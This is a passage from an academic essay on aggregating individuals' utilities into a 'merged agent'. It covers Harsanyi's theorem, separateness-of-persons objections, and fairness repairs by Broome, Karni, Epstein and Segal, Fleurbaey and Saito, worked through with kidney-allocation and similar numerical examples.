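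In Epstein and Segal's more disturbing version, surgeons can swap organs between people without risk or cost. When someone's organ fails, society could let that person bear the loss or force a randomly chosen person to exchange a healthy organ for the failed one. Each policy leaves one person with a failed organ, so if everyone's utilities are alike, the sum is the same under both. Epstein and Segal think that most people would reject the forced exchange, and their own approach rejects it because the person with the healthy organ now has the stronger claim to it. So the odd policies are at least as awkward for Harsanyi as for Diamond. But the reply requires the merged agent to remember which lotteries have already taken place, and an agent that looks only at future outcomes does not do this.

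### Which premise each example challenges

Sen also argued that someone can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still care about inequality. Suppose a judge compares two social states, one in which two people have welfare of 10 and 0, and another in which they have 5 and 2. The judge prefers the second state because it is less unequal, even though the total falls from 10 to 7. If the judge is consistent under risk, another set of numbers represents the judge's choices between lotteries over the different positions. In Sen's example, these numbers are 10 and 0 for the first state and 7 and 4 for the second. The second state now has the higher total, 11 compared with 10, because these numbers already include the judge's concern for equality.

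But these are the judge's numbers, and the people concerned might choose differently between lotteries over their own positions. The merged agent that took square roots of linear utilities had the same problem. Harsanyi advised critics who found his sum insufficiently egalitarian to keep the axioms of rationality and reject the premise that causes this conflict. He called that premise the individualism axiom, and it amounts to Pareto indifference. He warned that rejecting it would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns. In the cake example, the agent would waste 2% of the cake to avoid a toss that both people preferred.

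Someone who only wants the agent to halve Ngo's cake can follow this advice. The agent could assign a value of 1 to giving each person half the cake and 0 to giving either person all of it. A coin toss for the whole cake would then also be worth 0, so the agent would satisfy the independence axiom and still prefer to share the cake.

The advice doesn't help with the kidney. An agent that dislikes inequality dislikes "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it" equally, and it still values a coin toss at the average of the two, so it doesn't prefer the toss. The advice doesn't help the two AIs either, because half the universe is useless to each of them. The AIs can get an even chance by tossing a coin before they merge, and Alice and Bob can ask a doctor to toss one for them. But if either pair wants the merged agent itself to prefer the toss, they have to give up the independence axiom.

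## Testing the weighted sum: the separateness of persons

Whoever misses out on the kidney is no worse off than before, but maximizing a weighted sum can also mean making someone worse off to benefit others. The earlier policy did this by cutting Alice's utility from 6 to 3 and raising Bob's from 2 to 6. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, would approve of that policy if the numbers measured wellbeing. Between 1963 and 1974, four philosophers argued that utilitarians overlook the fact that people are separate individuals.

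David Gauthier was among the first to raise the separateness of persons as an objection, in *Practical Reasoning* (1963). According to *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012), his remedy was to give weight to equality as well as to total utility. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a utilitarian has to treat different people's competing claims as though they all came from one individual who would live all of their lives.

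John Rawls gave the best-known version of the separateness-of-persons objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because what matters is how much satisfaction their whole life contains. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this principle of choice from one person to society, and concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone who is sacrificed for others gets no greater good in return, and that "his is the only life he has".

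Rawls and Nozick drew different conclusions from the separateness of persons. Rawls wanted social institutions to favour the worst-off, once everyone had equal liberties and fair opportunities. Nozick defended rights that limit what anyone may do to a person, even to help the worst-off. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement to different views about which features of a person matter morally. So rejecting the weighted sum on these grounds doesn't determine what should replace it.

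### Whether Harsanyi treats a group as one person

Rawls's charge is partly about how people arrive at the sum. Scanlon (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that Rawls had in mind an impartial spectator who feels everyone's pleasures and pains as their own. Harsanyi's impartial observer is similar, because someone who might turn out to be either Alice or Bob can treat her loss and his gain as two possible results of a single gamble.

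The aggregation theorem, by contrast, rests on premises about consistency under risk and respect for unanimity. None of them treats the group as one person or assumes that Bob's gain makes up for Alice's loss. The online essay *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* restates the premises in plain words.

The theorem does apply one standard of individual choice to the group, since it requires the merged agent to be as consistent under risk as Alice and Bob are. Someone who shares Rawls's worry could object to that premise, as Diamond did. But the premise is much weaker than the claim that a group has a single life in which gains offset losses.

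This reply defends Harsanyi's argument but does not show that its conclusion is fair. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) note that many arguments for utilitarianism do not treat society as an individual, then consider whether utilitarianism's verdicts are still objectionable. We can ask the same question about the weighted sum, whatever argument led to it.

### Losses without compensation

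With equal weights, the merged agent accepts any change whose total gains exceed its total losses, even if the people who lose receive none of the gains.

Sen and Williams (1982) object in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that adding utilities together leaves out the individuals they belong to. They argue that persons count as individuals in this sum no more than petrol tanks do in an analysis of a country's petrol consumption.

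A defender can answer that the formula has a separate term for each person. Chappell and Meissner develop this reply with the case of Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoning victims. As a utilitarian, she can value each victim separately, be torn between them, and regret the death of the one she could not save. She would be treating them as replaceable if she instead felt the indifference of someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Similarly, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourn the one that burned.

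This answers the objection that adding makes people replaceable. But it does little for Alice, because an agent that regrets her loss makes the same choices as one that doesn't. She needs a reason to accept the loss, and Chappell and Meissner offer one. Bob also has only one life, and if Alice could veto every policy that made her worse off, he would stay at 2 so that she could keep 6.

The veto would also prevent the merged agent from changing any arrangement already on the frontier. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) reports an argument by the philosopher David Brink that if only a gain to the same person can compensate for a loss, a change that helps someone is acceptable only if it leaves nobody worse off. If Alice and Bob already had tickets to Amsterdam, the agent could never exchange them for tickets to Bangkok, however much Alice gained, because Bob would lose. The veto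 would also rule out taxing the rich to help the poor, and Brink points out that Rawls's own theory often requires such sacrifices.

A ban on all uncompensated losses is therefore too strong, and critics need to say which losses are unacceptable. They could do this by appealing to rights. A merged agent could first discard every option that violates someone's rights and then maximise the weighted sum over the remaining options. It could tax Alice, for example, but not remove one of her organs.

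Someone then has to justify the list of rights. Scanlon discusses a case by Derek Parfit in which Grey could give an organ to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more, yet most people think Grey may refuse. Scanlon considers life under a rule that gave each organ to whoever would benefit most. White couldn't rely on keeping the new organ, because someone else might benefit more from it. Everyone might therefore have good reason to prefer secure possession of their organs. Scanlon admits that Grey's right to refuse seems clearer than this comparison of reasons, which is awkward if the comparison is supposed to explain that right.

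Rights can also conflict with unanimity, as Sen and Williams point out. Suppose there is one copy of a scandalous book. Alice would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than have Bob read it. Bob would most like Alice to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each has a right to decide about their own reading, Alice declines and Bob reads the book, even though both would have preferred Alice to read it. An agent that enforced these rights would violate the Pareto condition, even though the choice involves no risk. Alice and Bob could avoid this outcome by agreeing to waive their rights, but only if people can trade such rights away.

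### Small gains to many people

The sum also lets many trivial gains outweigh one terrible loss. In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting its broadcast of a football match that a great many people are enjoying.

Suppose the pain would lower Jones's utility by 100 units, and stopping the match would lower each viewer's by 0.1. With equal weights, 1,000 viewers exactly balance Jones, so adding one more viewer makes the merged agent leave Jones in pain. Giving Jones 1,000 times the weight of a viewer only raises the required audience to just over a million. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* treats this as the theorem's most controversial consequence. If a benefit is the same for everyone and people have equal weights, giving it to a million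 people is a million times as good as giving it to one, so a large enough group can outweigh everything else.

Most people think the size of the audience is irrelevant. Chappell and Meissner reply that such intuitions are unreliable because nobody can really grasp the difference between a million and a billion. They also use an argument by Parfit against the principle that one extra year of life for one person is better than one extra minute for any number of others. If a community of just over a million people faced this choice once for each member, following the principle every time would give everyone one extra year. Choosing the minutes every time would give everyone about a million extra minutes, or nearly two years.

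Parfit shows that the principle is a bad policy when everyone takes a turn. Chappell and Meissner go further and argue that the value of each choice does not depend on the others, so giving people the minutes must be better even if the choice arises only once. A critic can reject that step. When everyone takes a turn, each person who gives up a year gets almost two years back in minutes, but in a single choice the person who gives up a year gets nothing back. Anyone who thinks compensation matters has a reason to treat the two differently.

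The premises about risk are a harder problem for the critic. Every broadcast carries some chance that a technician will be hurt. Suppose the merged agent thinks that the enjoyment of 1,001 viewers is worth a one-in-a-million chance of an accident like Jones's. If it maximises a weighted sum in which all viewers count alike, it must also think that the enjoyment of 1.001 billion viewers is worth a certain accident. To protect Jones however large the audience, it would have to refuse to impose even the smallest risk on a technician to entertain 1,001 people. People often take small risks for trivial pleasures, but usually the pleasures are partly their own, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match.

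#### Protecting the worst-off

Parfit suggested that Jones comes first because Jones is so much worse off than the viewers. A merged agent could therefore give priority to the worse off. This handles some cases better than refusing to add up different people's gains and losses. As Chappell and Meissner report, Parfit thought it clearly better to give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer than to give 50 more years to one adult. But as long as the extra weight given to the worse off is finite, a large enough audience will still outweigh Jones's pain.

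Under the maximin principle, no number of gains to better-off people can outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. Chappell and Meissner object that it would favour giving a lollipop to the most miserable person alive over preventing a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. Harsanyi feared that absolute priority for the poorest would lead to extreme redistribution and perhaps civil war. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark reply in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that economists have often used the principle to design taxes without getting extreme results, because very high taxes would discourage the work that pays for redistribution. They accept that other policies might have extreme consequences.

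Maximin may not even protect Jones. If Jones has had a wonderful life and one of the viewers has had the worst life of anyone affected, then under maximin the match would stay on for that viewer's sake. Maximin compares how well off people are overall, whereas the reaction to the transmitter room seems to depend largely on how much Jones would suffer.

#### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon's own theory holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle permitting it, though not necessarily the same person for each principle. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he compared individuals' reasons for rejecting a principle two people at a time. Jones's complaint is stronger than any single viewer's, so the station must stop the broadcast however many people are watching.

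The difficulty comes when the complaints are equal. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another before the tide rises. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing them in pairs gives no reason to save the five. Scanlon tried to let the additional people break the tie, but Michael Otsuka objected that nobody's personal complaint gets stronger because others share the rock. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon's 2002 admission that he had been under "no illusion" that he had solved the problem.

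The philosophers Alastair Norcross and Iwao Hirose deny that the separateness of persons is a good reason to reject adding across people. The rescue case supports them, because a ban on such adding would count against any theory that tells the rescuer to save the five.

Scanlon now calls the ban a mistake. He now argues that the person alone on the rock has to consider everyone else's reasons too. A reason held by one of the five counterbalances the single person's reason, and the other four still have theirs. The single person therefore can't reasonably reject a principle of saving the larger group. This lets numbers matter without treating the five as one victim, but it works only when everyone has the same amount at stake. Weighing deaths against cases of paraplegia would require an exchange rate between them, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller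 burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

Scanlon now appeals to relevance in the transmitter room case. The station doesn't have to consider viewers' enjoyment when it decides whether to relieve severe pain, so there is nothing to add up. The same enjoyment does matter when the station schedules routine maintenance, and it should choose an hour when few people are watching. This fits most people's reactions to both decisions, but no fixed weights can, because the viewers' weights would have to be positive for the maintenance and zero for the accident. Scanlon also accepts that deciding what is relevant is broadly a moral question, and that this makes the theory explain less.

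### The same numbers in one life and in two

The separateness of persons might also mean that a trade-off between two people needs a stronger justification than the same trade-off within one life. Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued for this in 2009, mainly as an objection to giving priority to the worse off. In *Equality versus Priority*, they adapt an example by Nagel in which a parent must move the family either to a city with specialist medical care or to a suburb with better schools and open spaces.

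In one case the parent has two children, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who will soon become disabled. In the other the parent has only Cathy, who has a 50% chance of becoming disabled. The parent has to choose before knowing whether Cathy will become disabled, and the move is permanent.

| | Utility if healthy | Utility if disabled | Sum for Ann and Ben | Expected utility for Cathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
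| City | 60 | 39 | 99 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 100 | 50 |

Cathy's expected utility is always half the sum for Ann and Ben, so with equal weights the suburb wins in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think choosing the suburb is reasonable for Cathy. Even if she becomes disabled, the parent can tell her that the suburb was the better bet for her. The parent can't say this to Ben, because only Ann could have benefited from the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve therefore think the parent should choose the city for Ben's sake.

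Giving Ben more than about 1.11 times Ann's weight would produce that choice. But if Ann were the one about to become disabled, the same weights would favour the suburb even more strongly. Comparing complaints by size alone doesn't help Ben either, because Ann would lose 10 in the city and he would lose only 9 in the suburb.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey show that the problem extends well beyond the sum. In a version of their example, Alice and Bob are children with a serious visual impairment, each with a utility of 0.8. A stranger can keep things as they are or let nature take its course. In the first gamble, Alice's sight might either improve or worsen, and Bob's stays the same. In the second, either Bob's sight might improve or Alice's might worsen.

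| | Good luck (50%) | Bad luck (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Alice 1, Bob 0.8 | Alice 0.7, Bob 0.8 | Alice 0.85, Bob 0.8 |
| Second gamble | Alice 0.8, Bob 1 | Alice 0.7, Bob 0.8 | Alice 0.75, Bob 0.9 |

The expected utilities add up to 1.65 in both gambles, compared with 1.6 if the stranger intervenes. Both gambles leave one child at 1 and the other at 0.8 with good luck, and one at 0.7 and the other at 0.8 with bad luck. Any rule that depends only on how many people end up at each level will treat the gambles alike, whether it adds utilities, gives priority to the worse off, follows maximin or measures the inequality of outcomes. Yet Alice bears the risk for her own benefit in the first gamble, while in the second she bears it for Bob's and ends up worse off than him whatever happens. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that some losses are small enough for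 the first gamble to be justified but too large for the second.

We can distinguish the gambles by caring about how equal people's chances are as well as their outcomes. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also sketch a "Competing Claims View", on which people have claims only when their own interests are at stake. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain, and the worse off they are than the people whose interests conflict with theirs. Alice has no competitor in the first gamble, but in the second her claim competes with Bob's. This view explains the difference well, but they leave open how to combine the claims of many people, so the view doesn't settle the transmitter room case.

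#### Two ways to deny the contrast

One reply draws on Parfit's work on personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that the stages of a life are linked by memories, intentions and other such connections, which come in degrees. If Alice at 80 is only weakly connected to Alice at 20, a gain at 80 may be poor compensation for a loss at 20. The boundary between her life and Bob's then seems less important. But the argument could equally make people more cautious about trade-offs within a life, instead of less cautious about trade-offs between lives. It also has little bearing on Cathy, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve made her a young teenager with a purely physical disability so that she would clearly be the same person in both futures.

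Porter defends giving priority to the worse off by denying that the verdict should change between one-person and two-person cases. In Otsuka and Voorhoeve's one-person case, one treatment would help if the patient became very severely impaired, and another would help if the impairment were slight. Porter finds it natural to guard against the worse future even if the patient slightly prefers the other treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people gave much more weight to the worst-off in trade-offs between people than in trade-offs within one life. The philosopher Greg Bognar has criticised this reading of the surveys.

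Porter's answer is consistent, but it means that a merged agent acting only for Cathy could send her to the city when the suburb offers her better prospects. This would break the Pareto condition in a group of one. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) shows that the problem can be worse in larger groups, where giving priority to the worse off sometimes favours acts that increase inequality, lower total wellbeing and worsen everyone's prospects.

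#### When everyone prefers the gamble

Respect for competing claims can also conflict with unanimity. In another case by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, Frank and Gwyneth each have a 50% chance of becoming disabled, and the parent knows that exactly one of them will. Each child has a higher expected utility in the suburb (50) than in the city (49.5). But whichever child becomes disabled will be in Ben's position, with a utility of 30 in the suburb while the other has 70. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city, even though both children would prefer the suburb if they cared only about their own prospects.

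In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Otsuka (2012) distinguishes the complaint that a decision was never a good bet for the person who lost from the complaint that it favoured someone better off whose interests conflicted with theirs. In this case, the disabled child in the suburb could make only the second complaint.

A parent who gave priority to whichever child had the lower expected utility could choose the city for Ben, the suburb for Cathy, and the suburb for Frank and Gwyneth. These choices would satisfy the Pareto condition in all three cases, but the parent would be ignoring the conflict that Frank and Gwyneth are certain to face later. Under the same rule, tossing a coin for the kidney would be better than giving it to either patient outright, so a merged agent that followed the rule would still have to give up the independence axiom.

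## Making the merged agent value equal chances or equal outcomes

A weighted sum gives the merged agent no reason to prefer a coin toss for the kidney to handing it to Alice. To give it one, we can describe the outcomes differently, let Alice and Bob themselves value fair procedures, or combine their utilities with another formula. Each of these changes gives up something Harsanyi assumed.

### Three lotteries

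Suppose that a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients, going without is worth 0, and the two scales are comparable. In the first lottery, one of the patients, Alice, is certain to get the only kidney. In the second, a fair coin decides who gets it. In the third, a courier carrying two kidneys has an even chance of arriving in time, so either both patients get one or neither does. Mongin and Pivato compare several rules on lotteries with these utilities.

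| | Good luck for Alice (50%) | Bad luck for Alice (50%) | Plain sum | Ex ante rule | Ex post rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award to Alice | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Courier | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The plain sum ties all three lotteries, because each has an expected total of 1.

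The ex ante rule in the table takes each person's expected utility and then adds the square roots. Square roots rise more and more slowly, so an expected utility of 0.5 each scores more than 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. (The Nash product of people's expected gains is also an ex ante rule, and it ranks the three lotteries the same way.)

The ex post rule first scores each possible result as the utility that, if both people had it, would give the same sum of square roots. If one patient has 1 and the other has 0, that utility is 0.25, since √0.25 + √0.25 = √1 + √0. The lottery's score is the average of these scores.

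Someone who cares about both chances and outcomes would probably rank the courier first, the toss second and the award last. But the ex ante rule ranks the courier and the toss equally, because both give each patient an even chance, and the ex post rule ranks the toss and the award equally, because both leave one patient with a kidney and the other without.

Suppose a fourth option is to give both patients dialysis, which is worth 0.45 to each of them for certain. Dialysis scores 1.34 under the ex ante rule, less than the toss, so the agent prefers the toss. Yet the agent also prefers dialysis for both to a kidney for Alice alone or for Bob alone, which are the only possible results of the toss. Under the ex post rule, dialysis scores 0.45 and beats the toss, so the agent chooses it even though both patients prefer the toss, which has an expected value of 0.5 for each.

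### Writing the unfairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome's repair keeps the weighted sum but changes how the outcomes are described. If a doctor gives the kidney to Alice without a toss, Bob goes without and is also treated unfairly. This is therefore a different outcome for him from losing a fair toss, even though his health is the same in both. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, Broome (1987) reads Harsanyi's theorem as a claim about people's good, so the unfairness can count against giving Alice the kidney even if Bob never finds out.

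Broome also holds that fairness requires treating people with equal claims equally, whether or not anyone's claim is satisfied. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness is perfect when all the candidates get the same quantity, even if they all get nothing. When a good can't be divided, Broome regards a lottery as a partial substitute, because it gives people with equal claims an equal chance.

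Suppose the unfairness of a direct award makes the patient who misses out worse off by 0.2, and the smaller unfairness that remains after a fair toss makes the loser worse off by 0.05. The totals are 0.8 for the award, 0.95 for the toss and 1 for the courier. A plain sum now ranks the lotteries in the order that seemed right. Destroying the kidney would be perfectly fair too, but its total is 0, so the agent would not do it.

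The independence axiom still holds because the toss is now a mixture of "Alice wins a fair toss" and "Bob wins a fair toss", and no longer includes the direct award. Each of these outcomes is worth 0.95, and the toss is worth their average.

But a similar redescription could justify almost any choice. Alice prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and the axiom requires her to keep that preference when both bookings carry the same risk of ending in Amsterdam. If she switched to Bangkok, she could explain that reaching Cardiff after nearly landing in Amsterdam is a different outcome from simply reaching Cardiff. If every such difference counts, no pattern of choices violates the axiom, and Harsanyi's theorem no longer rules anything out. Broome's theory of claims answers this worry by limiting which differences count as unfairness. But somebody still has to decide whether an unfair award lowers an outcome's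 value by 0.2 or 0.02, because neither the theorem nor the patients' wish for a kidney determines the number.

Broome also noticed a technical difficulty. Karni (1996) explains in *Social welfare functions and fairness* that the unfairness of a result may depend on what would have happened if chance had gone the other way. Harsanyi's premises apply to lotteries that mix outcomes in any proportion, so they would require the agent to have a view on a lottery with a 90% chance of "Alice wins a fair toss" and a 10% chance of "Bob wins a fair toss". This lottery contradicts itself, because a toss that Alice wins nine times in ten isn't fair.

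### Letting people value the procedure

Karni thinks that fairness lies at least partly in the process, so in Karni's model Alice and Bob rank procedures, such as "toss a coin for the kidney" or "give it to Alice". Their utility for a procedure need not rise linearly with their own chance of getting the kidney.

For example, suppose a procedure that gives Alice the kidney with probability *p* is worth √*p* to her and √(1 − *p*) to Bob. With equal weights, the sum is 1 if either patient is certain to get the kidney and peaks at about 1.41 when *p* is a half, so the merged agent now prefers the toss while still adding up utilities. Alice still wants better odds, but an extra percentage point matters less to her the more the odds already favour her. Karni interprets this as her sense of fairness.

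The independence axiom still holds for lotteries that select a procedure. Karni illustrates the distinction with a story by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. The children see a fair procedure if she tosses a coin in front of them, but an arbitrary decision if she tosses it in another room and announces the winner. With square-root utilities, the hidden toss is worth 0.5 to each child, the average of 1 and 0, while the open toss is worth about 0.71.

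Both tosses give each child the same chance of the ticket, so standard decision theory would treat them as equivalent. Karni has to drop this equivalence for choices between procedures. To defend this, Karni imagines people choosing behind a "veil of amnesia", where they know that they will later remember which procedure the group used but not how the group picked it.

Karni also proposes a test of whether people have such preferences. Three patients need one kidney, and the first has a 40% chance of getting it under either of two procedures. One procedure gives the second patient the remaining 60%, and the other splits it equally between the second and third. The first patient is indifferent if they care only about getting the kidney, but prefers the equal split if they value fair procedures.

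Some evidence suggests that people care about sharing chances. *Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito 2013) reports an experiment in which Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni asked 60 people to choose between receiving one euro, giving it to the Red Cross and an even lottery between the two. A quarter chose the lottery. Someone who satisfied the independence axiom would choose it only if they were indifferent between keeping the euro and giving it away. The experiment shows a willingness to share chances with a charity, which is quite different from a patient's willingness to share the chance of a kidney.

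This repair makes the merged agent only as fair as its members. If Alice and Bob care only about who gets the kidney, each one's utility rises in a straight line with their own chance of getting it, and the sum ties again. If the agent acts for a whole town where most people dislike Bob, their pleasure in an unfair procedure also counts, and it could outweigh his interest in a fair one. Karni's approach therefore suits a group whose members already want to treat each other fairly, but offers little to an unpopular member of any other group.

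### A formula for equal chances

Epstein and Segal put the concern for fairness in the merged agent's own preferences. Alice and Bob still satisfy the expected utility conditions, and the agent still obeys Strong Pareto. In place of the independence axiom, the agent satisfies two conditions about pairs of lotteries that it considers equally good:

- **Randomisation preference.** If one person prefers the first lottery and another person prefers the second, the agent strictly prefers tossing a fair coin between them.
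- **Mixture symmetry.** The agent is indifferent between a mixture of the two lotteries and the reverse mixture, such as a 2/3 chance of the first and a 1/3 chance of the second, or the other way round.

Epstein and Segal defend the second condition by arguing that indifference between two options expresses a judgement that the competing claims balance. An agent that then preferred to give one side better odds would contradict that judgement. They don't extend the condition to mixtures of three lotteries, because the extended version would make tossing a coin worthless.

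Epstein and Segal prove that, given continuity (no sudden jumps in the agent's preferences), the agent must rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The function can include squares of expected utilities and products of two people's expected utilities, as well as the terms of a weighted sum.

A quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry. If two lotteries are equally good, the graph of their mixture's value against the probability of the first is a parabola with both ends at the same height. Its peak is therefore in the middle, and each half mirrors the other.

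If expected utilities are combined by adding their square roots, a lottery's score follows a lopsided curve as its probabilities change. Giving Alice the kidney is as good as a treatment worth 0.25 to each patient, since both score 1. A lottery with a 75% chance of giving Alice the kidney and a 25% chance of the treatment scores 1.15, and reversing those chances gives a score of 1.09.

The simplest quadratic rule that treats two people alike, with utilities that are never negative, is

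W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities and λ is at least 0 but below 1. If λ were 1, W would be the square of their sum, and the agent would rank options exactly as the plain sum does. If λ is 0, only the product remains, and the agent follows the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero. At λ = ½, the award scores 0.5, while the toss and the courier each score 0.75.

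Epstein and Segal show that, for any number of people, this rule amounts to squaring the average expected utility and subtracting a multiple of the variance, which measures how spread out people's expected utilities are. With two people and λ = ½, W is three times the squared average minus the variance. Interpreting the rule this way requires Alice's and Bob's scales to share a meaningful zero as well as the common unit that a sum needs, because the agent has to know whether one of them expects twice as much as the other.

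The rule also handles unequal stakes. Suppose the kidney is worth 1.2 to Bob and 1 to Alice. With λ = ½, the agent would rather give it to Bob (0.72) than to Alice (0.5), but it prefers a fair toss (0.91) to both. The best lottery gives Bob a 59% chance. Karni objects that adding a small chance of a worse result to a better one should not be an improvement if the descriptions of the results already include everything about fairness. That is true in Karni's own model, but in Epstein and Segal's the descriptions leave fairness out, so a lottery can be better than giving Bob the kidney because it gives Alice a chance.

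These conditions fit Epstein and Segal's reply to Harsanyi that people's claims are no longer equal once a natural lottery has taken place. The agent is then no longer indifferent between the options, so randomisation preference does not require another draw.

The reply makes the agent's verdict depend on when it starts counting chances, which Epstein and Segal deliberately leave open. Someone who wants to send green-eyed people to war can still claim that the relevant lottery has already taken place.

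They also accept that many other curved functions could represent a concern for equal chances, and they rely mainly on mixture symmetry to single out the quadratic ones. If an agent only needs to prefer fair tosses, choosing between a quadratic function and a sum of square roots seems much less important than deciding to consider chances at all.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, criticises that decision using a larger version of the dialysis case. In his example, climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Either way, wellbeing will be much more unequal than it would have been without the change. But if each person's possible gains and losses cancel out in expectation, an agent that looks only at expectations considers the change harmless.

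Fleurbaey supports the criticism by imagining an adviser who shares the agent's values and knows what will happen. If this adviser would recommend preventing the change whichever scenario occurs, the agent can already work out the advice and should follow it. The argument seems decisive in the climate case, where everyone could have avoided the inequality. It is weaker in the case of a single kidney, because the adviser considers only who ends up with the kidney, while Bob's complaint is that he had no chance of getting it.

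### Formulas for equal outcomes

An agent that cares about results will spend more on preventing some disasters than one that cares about expectations. Mongin and Pivato report that Adler and Sanchirico think the ex post approach, which looks at results, is better at handling pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which threaten everyone slightly but may strike only a few people, very badly.

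Suppose 1,000 people each have a utility of 1, and one of them, nobody knows who, will drop to 0. Each person would give up at most 0.001 to prevent this, and an ex ante rule sets the same limit. The ex post rule in the table treats one person dropping to 0 as being as bad as everybody having 0.998, so the agent would take almost 0.002 from each person to prevent it. The agent accepts a lower total because the loss would otherwise fall entirely on one person.

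The most direct way to build such an agent is to add up the square roots of people's utilities in each result and then average these sums across results. This gives priority to the worse off, but it also makes the agent cautious on behalf of people who are not cautious themselves. Both patients would rather wait for the courier (expected utility 0.5) than have dialysis (0.45), and the courier leaves them equal whatever happens. The agent scores dialysis at 1.34 and the courier at 1, so it overrules them. Fleurbaey finds this hard to justify, because there is no inequality to prevent.

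Fleurbaey's own rule avoids the problem. It follows from three requirements:

- If one lottery's result is better than another's whatever happens, the agent prefers the first lottery.
- If there is no risk and everyone is better off under one option, the agent prefers that option.
- If everyone has the same utility as everyone else in every result, the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

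The agent can compare two lotteries by replacing each result with an equal distribution it considers just as good. By the first requirement, this can't change which lottery is better. Everyone now shares the same risk, so by the third requirement the agent compares expected utilities. (Fleurbaey's proof uses very slightly better or worse distributions to make the comparisons strict.) The ex post rule in the table works this way. The coin toss becomes 0.25 each for certain and the courier stays at 0.5, so the agent now waits for the courier.

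Some people think the agent should avoid shared risks more strongly than individuals do, because bad luck would be a catastrophe for everyone. Fleurbaey suspects they are worrying about later generations, whom the agent should already count as members of the group.

The rule also gives the verdicts that Otsuka and Voorhoeve wanted in their cases about the city and the suburb. In the suburb, a disabled child with 30 and a healthy one with 70 are together only as well off as two children with about 47.9 each. The equivalent figure for the city is 48.9, so the parent chooses the city for Ann and Ben, and also for Frank and Gwyneth. Cathy is an only child, so no inequality between siblings arises, and the parent chooses the suburb for her.

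The drawback is that the agent overrules Frank and Gwyneth, as it overrules the patients who prefer the toss to dialysis. Defenders say that people's expected utilities leave out the inequality that the gamble will create. It is reasonable for the agent to care about that inequality if it will have to justify its choice to the loser, but less reasonable if both people have considered the inequality and still want to gamble.

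The rule can also overrule someone whose gamble affects nobody else. Suppose Alice can choose between 0.45 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 0, while Bob's utility is fixed. If Bob has 0, the agent prefers the gamble, by 0.125 to 0.113. If Bob has 1, it prefers the safe option, by 0.70 to 0.63, because bad luck would leave Alice far behind him. Bob's utility can affect the choice even if he died long ago, and Fleurbaey acknowledges that having to consider the "utility of the dead" would be cumbersome. With the direct sum of square roots, the agent's preference between Alice's options doesn't depend on Bob's utility, but it always prefers the safe one.

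Fleurbaey's rule still ranks the toss and the award to Alice equally. Fleurbaey answers that if having had a fair chance matters to people, their utilities should already include it. This leads back to Broome's repair and the question of how bad unfairness is.

### Mixing the two concerns

An agent can care about both chances and outcomes by averaging an ex ante score and an ex post score. Saito derives a rule of this kind. If U measures how good a distribution is, taking inequality into account, the value of a lottery is

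δ × U(expected utilities) + (1 − δ) × expected value of U(utilities),

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. Saito's main model describes a partly selfish person who feels envy when others have more and guilt when they have less, but a more general version of the result also covers impartial measures.

One such measure, which Mongin and Pivato trace to the Gini index of inequality, adds three-quarters of the lower utility to a quarter of the higher one. With δ = ½, the award scores 0.25, the toss 0.375 and the courier 0.5. The agent now ranks all three lotteries as expected, without changing how the outcomes are described.

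The key premise is that one lottery is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good both in people's expectations and in its results. The courier and the toss offer equal chances, and the courier's results are more equal, so the toss can't be better. Saito also shows that the rule violates the independence axiom whenever the agent dislikes inequality and gives any weight to equal chances.

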